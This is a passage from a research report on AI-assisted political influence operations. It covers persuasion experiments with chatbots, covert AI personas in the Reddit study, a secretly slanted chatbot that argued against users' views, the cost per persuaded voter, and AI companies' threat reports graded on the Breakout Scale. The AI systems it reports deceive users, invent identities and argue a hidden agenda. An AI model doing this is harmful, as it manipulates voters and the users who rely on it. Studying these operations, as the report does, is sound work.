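To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. The operators apparently more than doubled their output without making it noticeably less persuasive.

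That is good evidence of uplift, with some limits. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site, such as extra staff, and the slowdown before the switch suggests that the operators may have been changing more than how they wrote articles. They also compared an early language model's output with articles that people had written for established outlets, so the result probably understates what current models can do. The participants read the articles because a survey asked them to, so it would take a different study to find out how many Americans chose to read DC Weekly and whether it changed their minds.

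Wack and colleagues' paper came out 16 months after the BBC's report, much sooner than the IRA studies. The researchers could collect their data from a public website without waiting for a platform to release it.

### Newer counts of output

More recent work has followed output across many operations at once, with conflicting results. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social media analysis company Graphika, examined well-documented campaigns including Doppelganger and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low.

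For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a 2026 summary, the American contractor Two Six Technologies trained a model to recognise inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared them from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, the accounts halved their number of posts. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages rose from two to six. More of these accounts also fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

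The two findings may describe different kinds of operation. Graphika chose campaigns that investigators already knew well, and prolific campaigns are easier to notice. Two Six Technologies left out accounts created to push a single story and accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. If operators have moved to such accounts, the number of posts in the company's data would fall even if the true number had risen. Its model may also fail to detect accounts that use AI to behave more like people.

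Neither source measures effects. Two Six Technologies found that a typical account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. The followers of those accounts would be a good starting point for a study of effects, which would need data on what those people believed before they followed the accounts.

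### The records a faster study would need

Platforms hold most of the essential records. Until 2022, Twitter often gave researchers its data on the networks it removed. DiResta describes one of the last such releases in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. On 26 October 2022, Twitter shared the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Researchers published their analysis on 1 November and found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, had received no likes.

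In 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, around 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. It did not say how many people had seen those posts or what the other accounts had done. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, reconstructed some of the activity from outside the company. According to DiResta, who used to do this kind of analysis for a living and has an interest in its return, he found essentially no audience.

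Researchers can study an operation's output and engagement from its posts alone. Measuring its effect also requires records of exposure and attitudes, which someone has to start keeping before anyone knows about the operation.

| Record | Who would keep it | What its absence has meant |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, retweets and account IDs, including deleted ones | Platforms | Bail and colleagues could not count people who saw retweets |
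| Logs of which posts each user was shown | Platforms | Eady and colleagues knew only what people could have seen |
| Dates on which accounts were blocked | Platforms | Almond and colleagues had to infer when IRA accounts disappeared |
| Regular interviews with the same people | Universities and polling firms | Bail and colleagues' main survey began 11 months after the 2016 election |
| Browsing histories | Volunteers who donate them to researchers | Wack and colleagues could study DC Weekly's articles but not its readers |

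Exposure logs have become more important since 2016. Eady and colleagues could rebuild a feed from the list of accounts a person followed. That method misses posts that a platform recommends from accounts the person doesn't follow. It also misses private messages, where an AI persona may be talking to one person at a time. To measure exposure to either, researchers need the platform's own log or a copy of what appeared on the user's screen.

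Data donation, in which people give researchers a copy of their own records, can fill some of these gaps without a platform's help. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 election campaign that combined survey answers from 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 with YouTube browsing histories, some TikTok histories, charitable donations and voter files. The experiment studied openly political video creators rather than a covert operation. People who followed progressive creators, with quizzes as an incentive, moved to the left on policy. Sustained exposure to social media can evidently change attitudes, at least when people pay attention.

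A panel of that size would still be too small to detect the effects of most influence operations. If an operation reached 5 per cent of the panel, only about 236 members would have been exposed. Detecting a 2-point shift among exposed members would take a panel of roughly 20,000 people, even if earlier interviews predicted later answers as well as they do in the table above. Panels of volunteers also tend to miss people who distrust researchers, and these may be the very people the operation's organisers are targeting.

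Platforms can reduce the work by doing the matching themselves. Panel members could agree in advance to let a platform check their accounts against its logs. When the platform removed an operation, it would tell the researchers how many of the operation's posts each consenting member had been shown. The researchers would then interview exposed members and similar unexposed ones, and would not need data on anyone else. Because earlier interviews would already be on file, only one more round of interviews and the analysis would remain. That could reasonably take a few months, whereas five years passed between the Senate hearing and Eady and colleagues' results.

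These studies depend on how long platforms keep their exposure logs, by choice or by law. The IRA had been posting for about four years when Twitter released its archive. If a platform deletes its logs after one year and an operation goes unnoticed for three, the records of the first two years will be gone by the time anyone discovers the operation.

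## Experiments on persuasion by AI, open and covert

Eady and colleagues could study the IRA's effect only after the operation had run and Twitter had released its records. An experiment avoids that wait. Researchers choose which messages participants see, so they can measure how persuasive a kind of message is before any operator uses it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group, which typically chats about something harmless. Everyone rates the statement again. If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the estimated effect is 8 points. Some researchers ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

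Experimenters choose at random who talks with a persuasive chatbot, so without the chatbot the two groups would, on average, have given the same answers. Observational studies have to approximate this counterfactual. But experimenters also arrange the conversations, usually by paying participants, so they learn how a conversation affects someone who has it, but not how many people would choose to have one.

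### Two large studies from December 2025

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged across the versions of the experiment, opinions moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

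In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada or Poland. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the 2,306 American participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. About 1,500 people took part in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

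Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the rise in support for the chatbot's candidate, in percentage points.

| Chatbot's candidate | Compared with people who met the rival's chatbot | Compared with the same people's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
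| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AFP that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents had switched. That is close to the Canadian figures in the first column, which compare people pushed one way with people pushed the other. An influence operation usually argues for only one side, so the figures in the second column, which are about a third lower, are a better guide to what it could achieve. The effects were smallest in the United States, presumably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary in Nature, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

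### Why facts persuade, including false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots eight persuasion strategies. Telling them to offer facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect on votes fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

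How a model was trained made more difference than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, while using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points. The British team also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change someone's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is freely available and small enough to run on a laptop, so an operator could do the same on its own machine.

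The researchers' AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions, probably because a chatbot that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs short of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

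### What this implies for Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica sold its services on the claim that a message works better if it fits the recipient's personality. The best-known evidence for this came from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), which covered more than 3.5 million people. Adverts that matched a person's psychological profile brought 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more online purchases than mismatched or impersonal ones, according to Scientific American. An effect on purchases is only weak evidence that matched adverts would change votes.

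Later tests on political opinions found much less benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor messages to each reader and found no significant advantage over generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result. The much larger British study did detect a benefit, but of only 0.43 points.

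The British chatbots had better information than Cambridge Analytica. They had each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also had nine further details, such as age and party. Kogan's scores were guesses based on Facebook likes. Even if the firm did everything it advertised, its tailoring probably added little, although these experiments used text rather than video adverts.

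### Expert persuaders and a ten-month follow-up

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage apparently came from making more claims in the time available.

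The team also measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found a faster early decline, from about 13 points to 5 in five weeks. The same conversation could therefore matter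 several times as much in the last week of a campaign as it would the previous spring.

A common doubt about such experiments is that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up also helps to answer this doubt, because few people would keep that up for ten months.

### Experiments on people who did not know

People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also resist it. Two groups of researchers avoided both problems by not telling their subjects anything.

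Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users, hid some of the negative posts from another, and hid posts at random from control groups. The researchers counted emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones.

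The public learned of the experiment from the researchers' paper, 29 months later. Critics objected that accepting Facebook's general terms did not amount to informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided that it did not need to review the experiment, and the journal later published an expression of concern. Because users did not know about the experiment, they had no reason to write more cheerfully or gloomily to please the researchers. But their words may reflect imitation as much as mood, and the experiment tested neither AI nor political persuasion. It is relevant here mainly for its speed, since a platform that controls both what users see and the records of their behavior can measure a tiny effect within a week.

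Researchers from the University of Zurich ran the second experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

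Members of the forum award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

The forum's members heard about the experiment on 26 April 2025, more than five months after it began, and only because the researchers had told the moderators. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Reddit issued legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the study. The university defended its approval of the project but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

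The Reddit experiment was more realistic than a survey because its subjects chose to argue with strangers they believed were human. But the forum attracts people who say they are willing to change their minds. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers had to discard more than half because the posts had since disappeared. The researchers compared the AI comments with the forum's ordinary comments rather than with those of a randomly assigned group. The AI accounts' invented life stories may also have accounted for some of the persuasion.

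Hiding that a persuader is an AI may not make it much more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a person and another as an AI, and the two were equally persuasive. Hiding an AI's agenda probably matters more, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

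### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on people who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. Then they gave a random part of the group a version with secret instructions. This version argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

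After eight weeks, the slanted chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which some users of the ordinary chatbot had at the end, moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot, the slanted chatbot gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21. The slanted chatbot's true effect on the ballot could easily be zero, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

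Much of the difference was due to a lack of opportunities to mention basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the topic because it comes up easily when people talk about money or work, and they paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. But after five weeks, only a third of users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent.

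The argument's rarity only partly explains the slanted chatbot's weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who encountered the argument moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The slanted chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing exaggerates the contrast because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as that of the conversations with GPT-4o, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, still four times the effect of the slanted chatbot.

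Users of the slanted chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried recruiting people for political conversations with a chatbot and estimated the cost per persuaded voter, using the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. The middle column gives their estimates. The last column shows what the estimates would be if 14 per cent of every laboratory effect survives outside the laboratory.

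| Method | Published estimate | If 14 per cent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Facebook or Instagram invitation | $74 | $529 |
| Chatbot, through an invitation offering $1 | $53 | $379 |
| Chatbot, on a paid survey site | $48 | $343 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $100 | $7 |

In the published estimates, the chatbot is assumed to keep all of its laboratory effect and the advert only 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose 1 per cent to be cautious, as it was the lowest answer from 12 experts they asked about adverts. The median was 14 per cent. Applying 14 per cent to both makes the advert far cheaper. Nobody knows the right figure for chatbots, though people who choose to talk to one are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports almost the same range, $48 to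 $75, for the journal version.

Newer models may also persuade better. Chen and colleagues had found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign adverts, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models outperform the adverts.

AI has made arguments cheap to produce, but it hasn't made an audience cheap to reach. Computing cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending went on getting people to talk.

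### From the laboratory to a population

To estimate how many people an operation persuades, researchers can multiply four numbers:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × persuasion per person × share that persists

Chen and colleagues' invitation offering $1 provides a small example. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, or 0.88 per cent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. With an immediate effect of 13 points, of which 38 per cent lasts five weeks, the result is

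8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 3.6

or about four people. A low and a high case for a larger operation, using published values, show how much each term matters.

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 255,000 | 32 million | 125 |
| Share who engage | 0.88% | 5.75% | 6.5 |
| Persuasion per person | 1.4 points | 21 points | 15 |
| Share that persists | 14% | 42% | 3 |
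| People persuaded | about 4 | about 162,000 | about 37,000 |

The low figure for reach is the total views of the AI newsreader videos that OpenAI described, and the high figure is the estimated number of American Twitter users with an IRA post in their feeds. The high figure for engagement is the share of American conversations with Claude that touched on politics, policy or social issues in a week of September 2026, a generous stand-in for how often people would accept an invitation to discuss politics. The persuasion figures come from the experiments with the pro-Trump chatbot and the open conversation about basic income. The persistence figures come from the follow-ups at five to ten months and at one month.

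Reach contributes most to the uncertainty. Its factor of 125 makes up nearly half of the total gap on a logarithmic scale, compared with about a quarter for persuasion per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument more generally. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

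The high case is an extreme. Few people who scroll past a post will start a long conversation with its author, and as an operation reaches more people, the added people will usually be less interested. The formula also leaves out people who hear a claim second-hand.

Even a rough calculation could shorten the evaluation delay. In the port case, the platform's records showed that 25,000 people had seen the contractor's comments, and changing the result would have required more than 4,500 switched votes. In the British study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points. If all 25,000 people had read such a message, and each point of opinion change had shifted the vote by a point, about 1,800 votes would have switched. An analyst could have calculated this the day the case became public, 20 months before the university's estimate. The calculation would be unreliable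 if many of those people had also had long conversations with the contractor's personas, so the analyst would also need the platform's records of replies and private messages.

### Large risk or scarce attention

Some researchers infer a large risk from what one conversation can do. Rand told AFP that the effects were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that influence will go to whoever can deploy the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that decide which positions those systems argue for. They also found that people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so people's own judgment may offer little protection.

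Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because few people choose to have such conversations. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, when only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics also tend to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

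The two sides accept much of the same evidence. Hackenburg's team said in both of its large studies that a lack of attention might limit persuasion, and Velez and colleagues agree that an open conversation can be very persuasive. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give conversations that are still rare. If people come to rely on chatbots for political advice, more of them will engage, and results from paid participants will become a better guide to ordinary life.

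On present evidence, the scarce-attention argument is stronger for an operation that has to find its own audience. It is weaker for operators who target a few hundred officials, because they can cultivate each one, and for a company whose chatbot already has an audience. If 10 million voters used the same slanted chatbot, a 1-point shift would be 100,000 votes, though Velez and colleagues' estimate is also compatible with no shift.

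## What AI companies' threat reports reveal, and when

Reach is the most uncertain of the four numbers that determine how many people an operation persuades. Much of the public evidence about the reach of operations that use AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they found on their own services. An AI company can notice an operation before its first post appears. But companies seldom publish the date they noticed an operation, so readers can rarely tell how long a company waited before publicly reporting it.

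### What an AI company can see

Social media platforms usually notice an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic can sometimes notice one earlier, because operators ask Claude to help them plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material.

These conversations can also show how an operation is run, which its audience could not learn from what it broadcasts. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, produced daily content for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user had Claude score journalists' articles against political criteria, recommend whom to fire, and draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

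Once content is published, an AI company can't directly see what happens to it, so its investigators rely on public posts, other companies' data and press reports. OpenAI found comments on X and Telegram that exactly matched text its users had generated for the Rybar network, but it could not establish how the text had got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

Operators also divide their work among several models. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to invent news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator's software requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably gave the prompts to another company's model. Anthropic therefore had the scripts, and another AI company may have had the pictures, but only the video platforms knew how many people watched.

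### From a signal to a publication

Seven of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 began with the company's own detection systems or investigations. The other two began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to the network in Bangui, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Social media companies can also provide tips, as Meta did when it gave OpenAI the lead for "No Bell", a Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites.

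Investigators then search for the generated text online, try to identify the operator and ban the accounts. They pass domain names and account names to other companies and build new detection tools based on the operator's habits. They can do all this without publishing a report.

A ban ends the operator's access to one company's models, but it leaves the operation's websites and social media accounts in place. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned Russian users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI had shared. But the institute's website was still publishing new material on 3 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed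 Reputations*.

### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the kill chain, introduced the scale in 2020 and updated it in an essay for a Carnegie Endowment collection, Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Investigators grade an operation by how many communities have seen its content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group. A newspaper or a celebrity can count as a platform.

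| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, when influencers in four places picked up its content in late 2020 |
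| 4 | Mainstream media, which report it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets by Internet Research Agency accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities, including politicians | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | A direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

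Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who have incomplete data and must decide quickly which operation to pursue. He says it measures "potential impact", and that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much larger datasets. Wide spread doesn't show that an operation succeeded, though a failure to spread is good evidence that it failed, because people can't respond to content they never see.

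A long operation can receive different grades at different moments. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 appeared on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers and on a cluster of Twitter accounts. Only those Twitter accounts shared it, which put it in Category 2. Another Spamouflage video reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. A company that gives a whole operation one grade has to choose whether to grade its usual result or its best one.

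### The grades companies gave in 2026

The table covers Anthropic's nine cases and the main ones that OpenAI published in 2026.

| Operation | Company and month | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | OpenAI, October | 5 | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |
| Central African radio (Russia) | Anthropic, September | 4 | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets |
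| "Trolling Stone", in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | OpenAI, February | Low 4 | A few Argentine news sites |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | OpenAI, February | Low 4 | African news sites |
| "Fish Food" (Rybar) | OpenAI, February | High 3 | Many X and Telegram accounts |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI, August | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and other platforms |
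| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Anthropic, September | 3 | Iranian messaging apps and foreign platforms |
| Pro-Awami League news (Bangladesh) | Anthropic, September | 3 | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (United Arab Emirates) | Anthropic, September | 3 | Several social media platforms |
| About 70 false news sites (France) | Anthropic, September | 2 | Its own sites and X accounts |
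| Malaysian election platform (Turkey) | Anthropic, September | 2 | Its own accounts and news site |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Anthropic, September | 2 | Its own media and accounts |
| Pro-government posts (Kenya) | Anthropic, September | 1 | One platform |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | OpenAI, June | 1 | X |
| Russian state media desks, including Moldova | Anthropic, September | None | Telegram, news sites and broadcasts |
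| "Cyber special operations" (China) | OpenAI, February | None | More than 200 platforms, by the user's account |

The operations that spread furthest used audiences that others had already built. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. Radio Lengo Songo had been on the air for years, and All Eyes on Wagner traced its creation and funding to the Wagner Group in 2017. The operators also got onto the national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime.

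The "No Bell" operation relied on the reputation of news sites. Many of its articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Vanguard reported that some of the operation's articles also reached Microsoft's news portal, MSN.

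"Fish Food" provided something close to a natural experiment, because a user had the same model generate seven tweets at the same moment with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The first account had about 730 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so the number of followers probably accounts for most of the difference, although the tweets' wording also varied.

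A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. "Trolling Stone" reached Category 4 because regional news sites published a few of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. "Fish Food" stayed in Category 3 even though one tweet had more than 150,000 views.

The Central African case also fits the definition of Category 4 only loosely. If Wagner created the radio station, content aired there had not broken out to independent media, although local outlets also carried the content. Anthropic did not grade the Russian state media desks. The scale is hard to apply to broadcasters like RT, which have an audience before the operation starts.

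The grades have risen since 2024. None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise is weak evidence that operations have become more successful, because companies choose which cases to publish, and one article in a regional newspaper can lift an operation from Category 2 to Category 4.

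### About 70 news sites and a missing date

In mid-2025, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, set up about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. It gave each one a matching X account and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. Its software sent Claude standard instructions that fixed the format, length and number of links, so the agency could publish the results automatically. It sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences.

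Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response. The sites took different sides in different countries, which suggests the agency was working for paying clients. They ran 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, usually supporting its government. Anthropic suspected a client with an interest in that country's conflict with Rwanda but could not identify one.

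| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | The agency creates most of the fake accounts |
| 11 September 2025 | The sites publish almost identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Anthropic bans the agency, on a date it has not given |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the case |

Between 13 and 15 months passed from the creation of the accounts to publication. It is unclear how much of that was detection delay. Anthropic wrote that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the matching articles appeared, so the date could refer to either the detection or the behavior.

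If Anthropic noticed the articles that day, the detection delay was between six weeks and three and a half months, and the disclosure delay was one day short of a year. The ban came at least 81 days after detection. But investigators may have found the articles later and given the date they appeared. In that case, the detection delay could have been as long as 15 months and the disclosure delay as short as ten days.

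The two readings point to different remedies, and one more date would settle which is right. If the first is right, the public could have learned of the network almost a year sooner without better detection. If the second is right, faster publication might have saved very little time.

Anthropic also says it disrupted the network early, before it could build a genuine audience. But the ban came at least four months after the agency created most of its accounts. The lack of an audience may therefore have more to do with the sites than with the speed of the ban.

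### Content for the Moldovan election

Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. The same user turned Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the website of the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them, which made a single claim look like several independent reports.

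Anthropic's report covers accounts that it banned from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least 64 days after the vote. Anthropic published the case 347 days after the vote. Publishing it on the day of the ban would still have been too late for Moldovan voters. To help them, Anthropic would have had to detect the user earlier or, if it already suspected the user in September, act faster.

The case also shows how little an AI company may know about an operation's audience. Anthropic found one Telegram post, with about 2,000 views, that exactly matched Claude's text, and it found similar headlines at RIA Novosti. It could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. The view count therefore covers only one post, and nobody has estimated how the whole effort affected the vote.

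The Kenyan case was better timed, because Anthropic published it the year before the 2027 general election. The operator generated tweets in batches of 50, and some of the tweets claimed that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the vote.

Disclosure is delayed partly because companies publish cases in batches. Anthropic released threat reports in March, August and November 2025, but the next one came ten months later, so the cases it stopped in December went undisclosed the longest.

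OpenAI has sometimes been quicker. "Trolling Stone" registered its Facebook pages in mid-October 2025, and OpenAI described the operation 19 weeks later in the report that accompanied *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026). It published the Burke Institute case separately. Its investigators had examined the institute's website by 17 July 2026, so the disclosure delay was at least 39 days. The operation's age is less certain. The website's registration dates from February 2025, but *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found no archived articles there from before October 2025.

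### How "Stop News" lost a category

OpenAI first described "Stop News" in a report that accompanied *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (9 October 2024). The operators were in Russia and seemed to work for a marketing company. They used ChatGPT to write articles in English and French and to produce an unusually large number of images, which they posted on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain.

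Some of the British-looking sites appeared to have "information partnerships" with real organisations. The Independent's *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns* mentioned a Yorkshire church, a Welsh school and a group of Californian chambers of commerce. The organisations' own websites described the partnerships, which suggested that real people had dealt with the operation. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 3 mainly for that reason, but noted that it was unclear how the partnerships had been set up.

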